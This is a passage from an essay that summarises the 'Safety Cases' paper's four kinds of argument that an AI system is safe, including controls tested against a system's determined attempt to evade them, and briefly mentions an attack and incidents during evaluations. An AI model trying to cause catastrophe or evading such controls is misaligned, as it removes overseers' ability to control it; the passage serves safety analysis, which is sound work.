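*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer might use to show that a system is safe. One is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Tests of its abilities can support this argument without any translation, but the argument weakens as the system improves, and Pachocki warns that it is becoming harder to measure exactly how capable AI is. Another is that outside controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one. This also requires no translation, as long as the developer understands what the system can access and has tested the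 controls against a determined attempt to evade them.

To argue that the system could be trusted even though it could cause a catastrophe, a developer would need to know how its goals and concepts would apply in new situations. Good behaviour in tests is evidence, but Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The argument would be very hard to make if people could not translate the relevant concepts. The last option is to rely on AI advisers that judge the system safe, but the developer would then need evidence that those advisers are trustworthy too.

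For now, developers would have to rely mainly on limited abilities or tested controls to argue that a system with untranslatable concepts is safe. They would need to make that argument before training and testing the system, because both the Hugging Face attack and the Claude incidents happened during evaluations.
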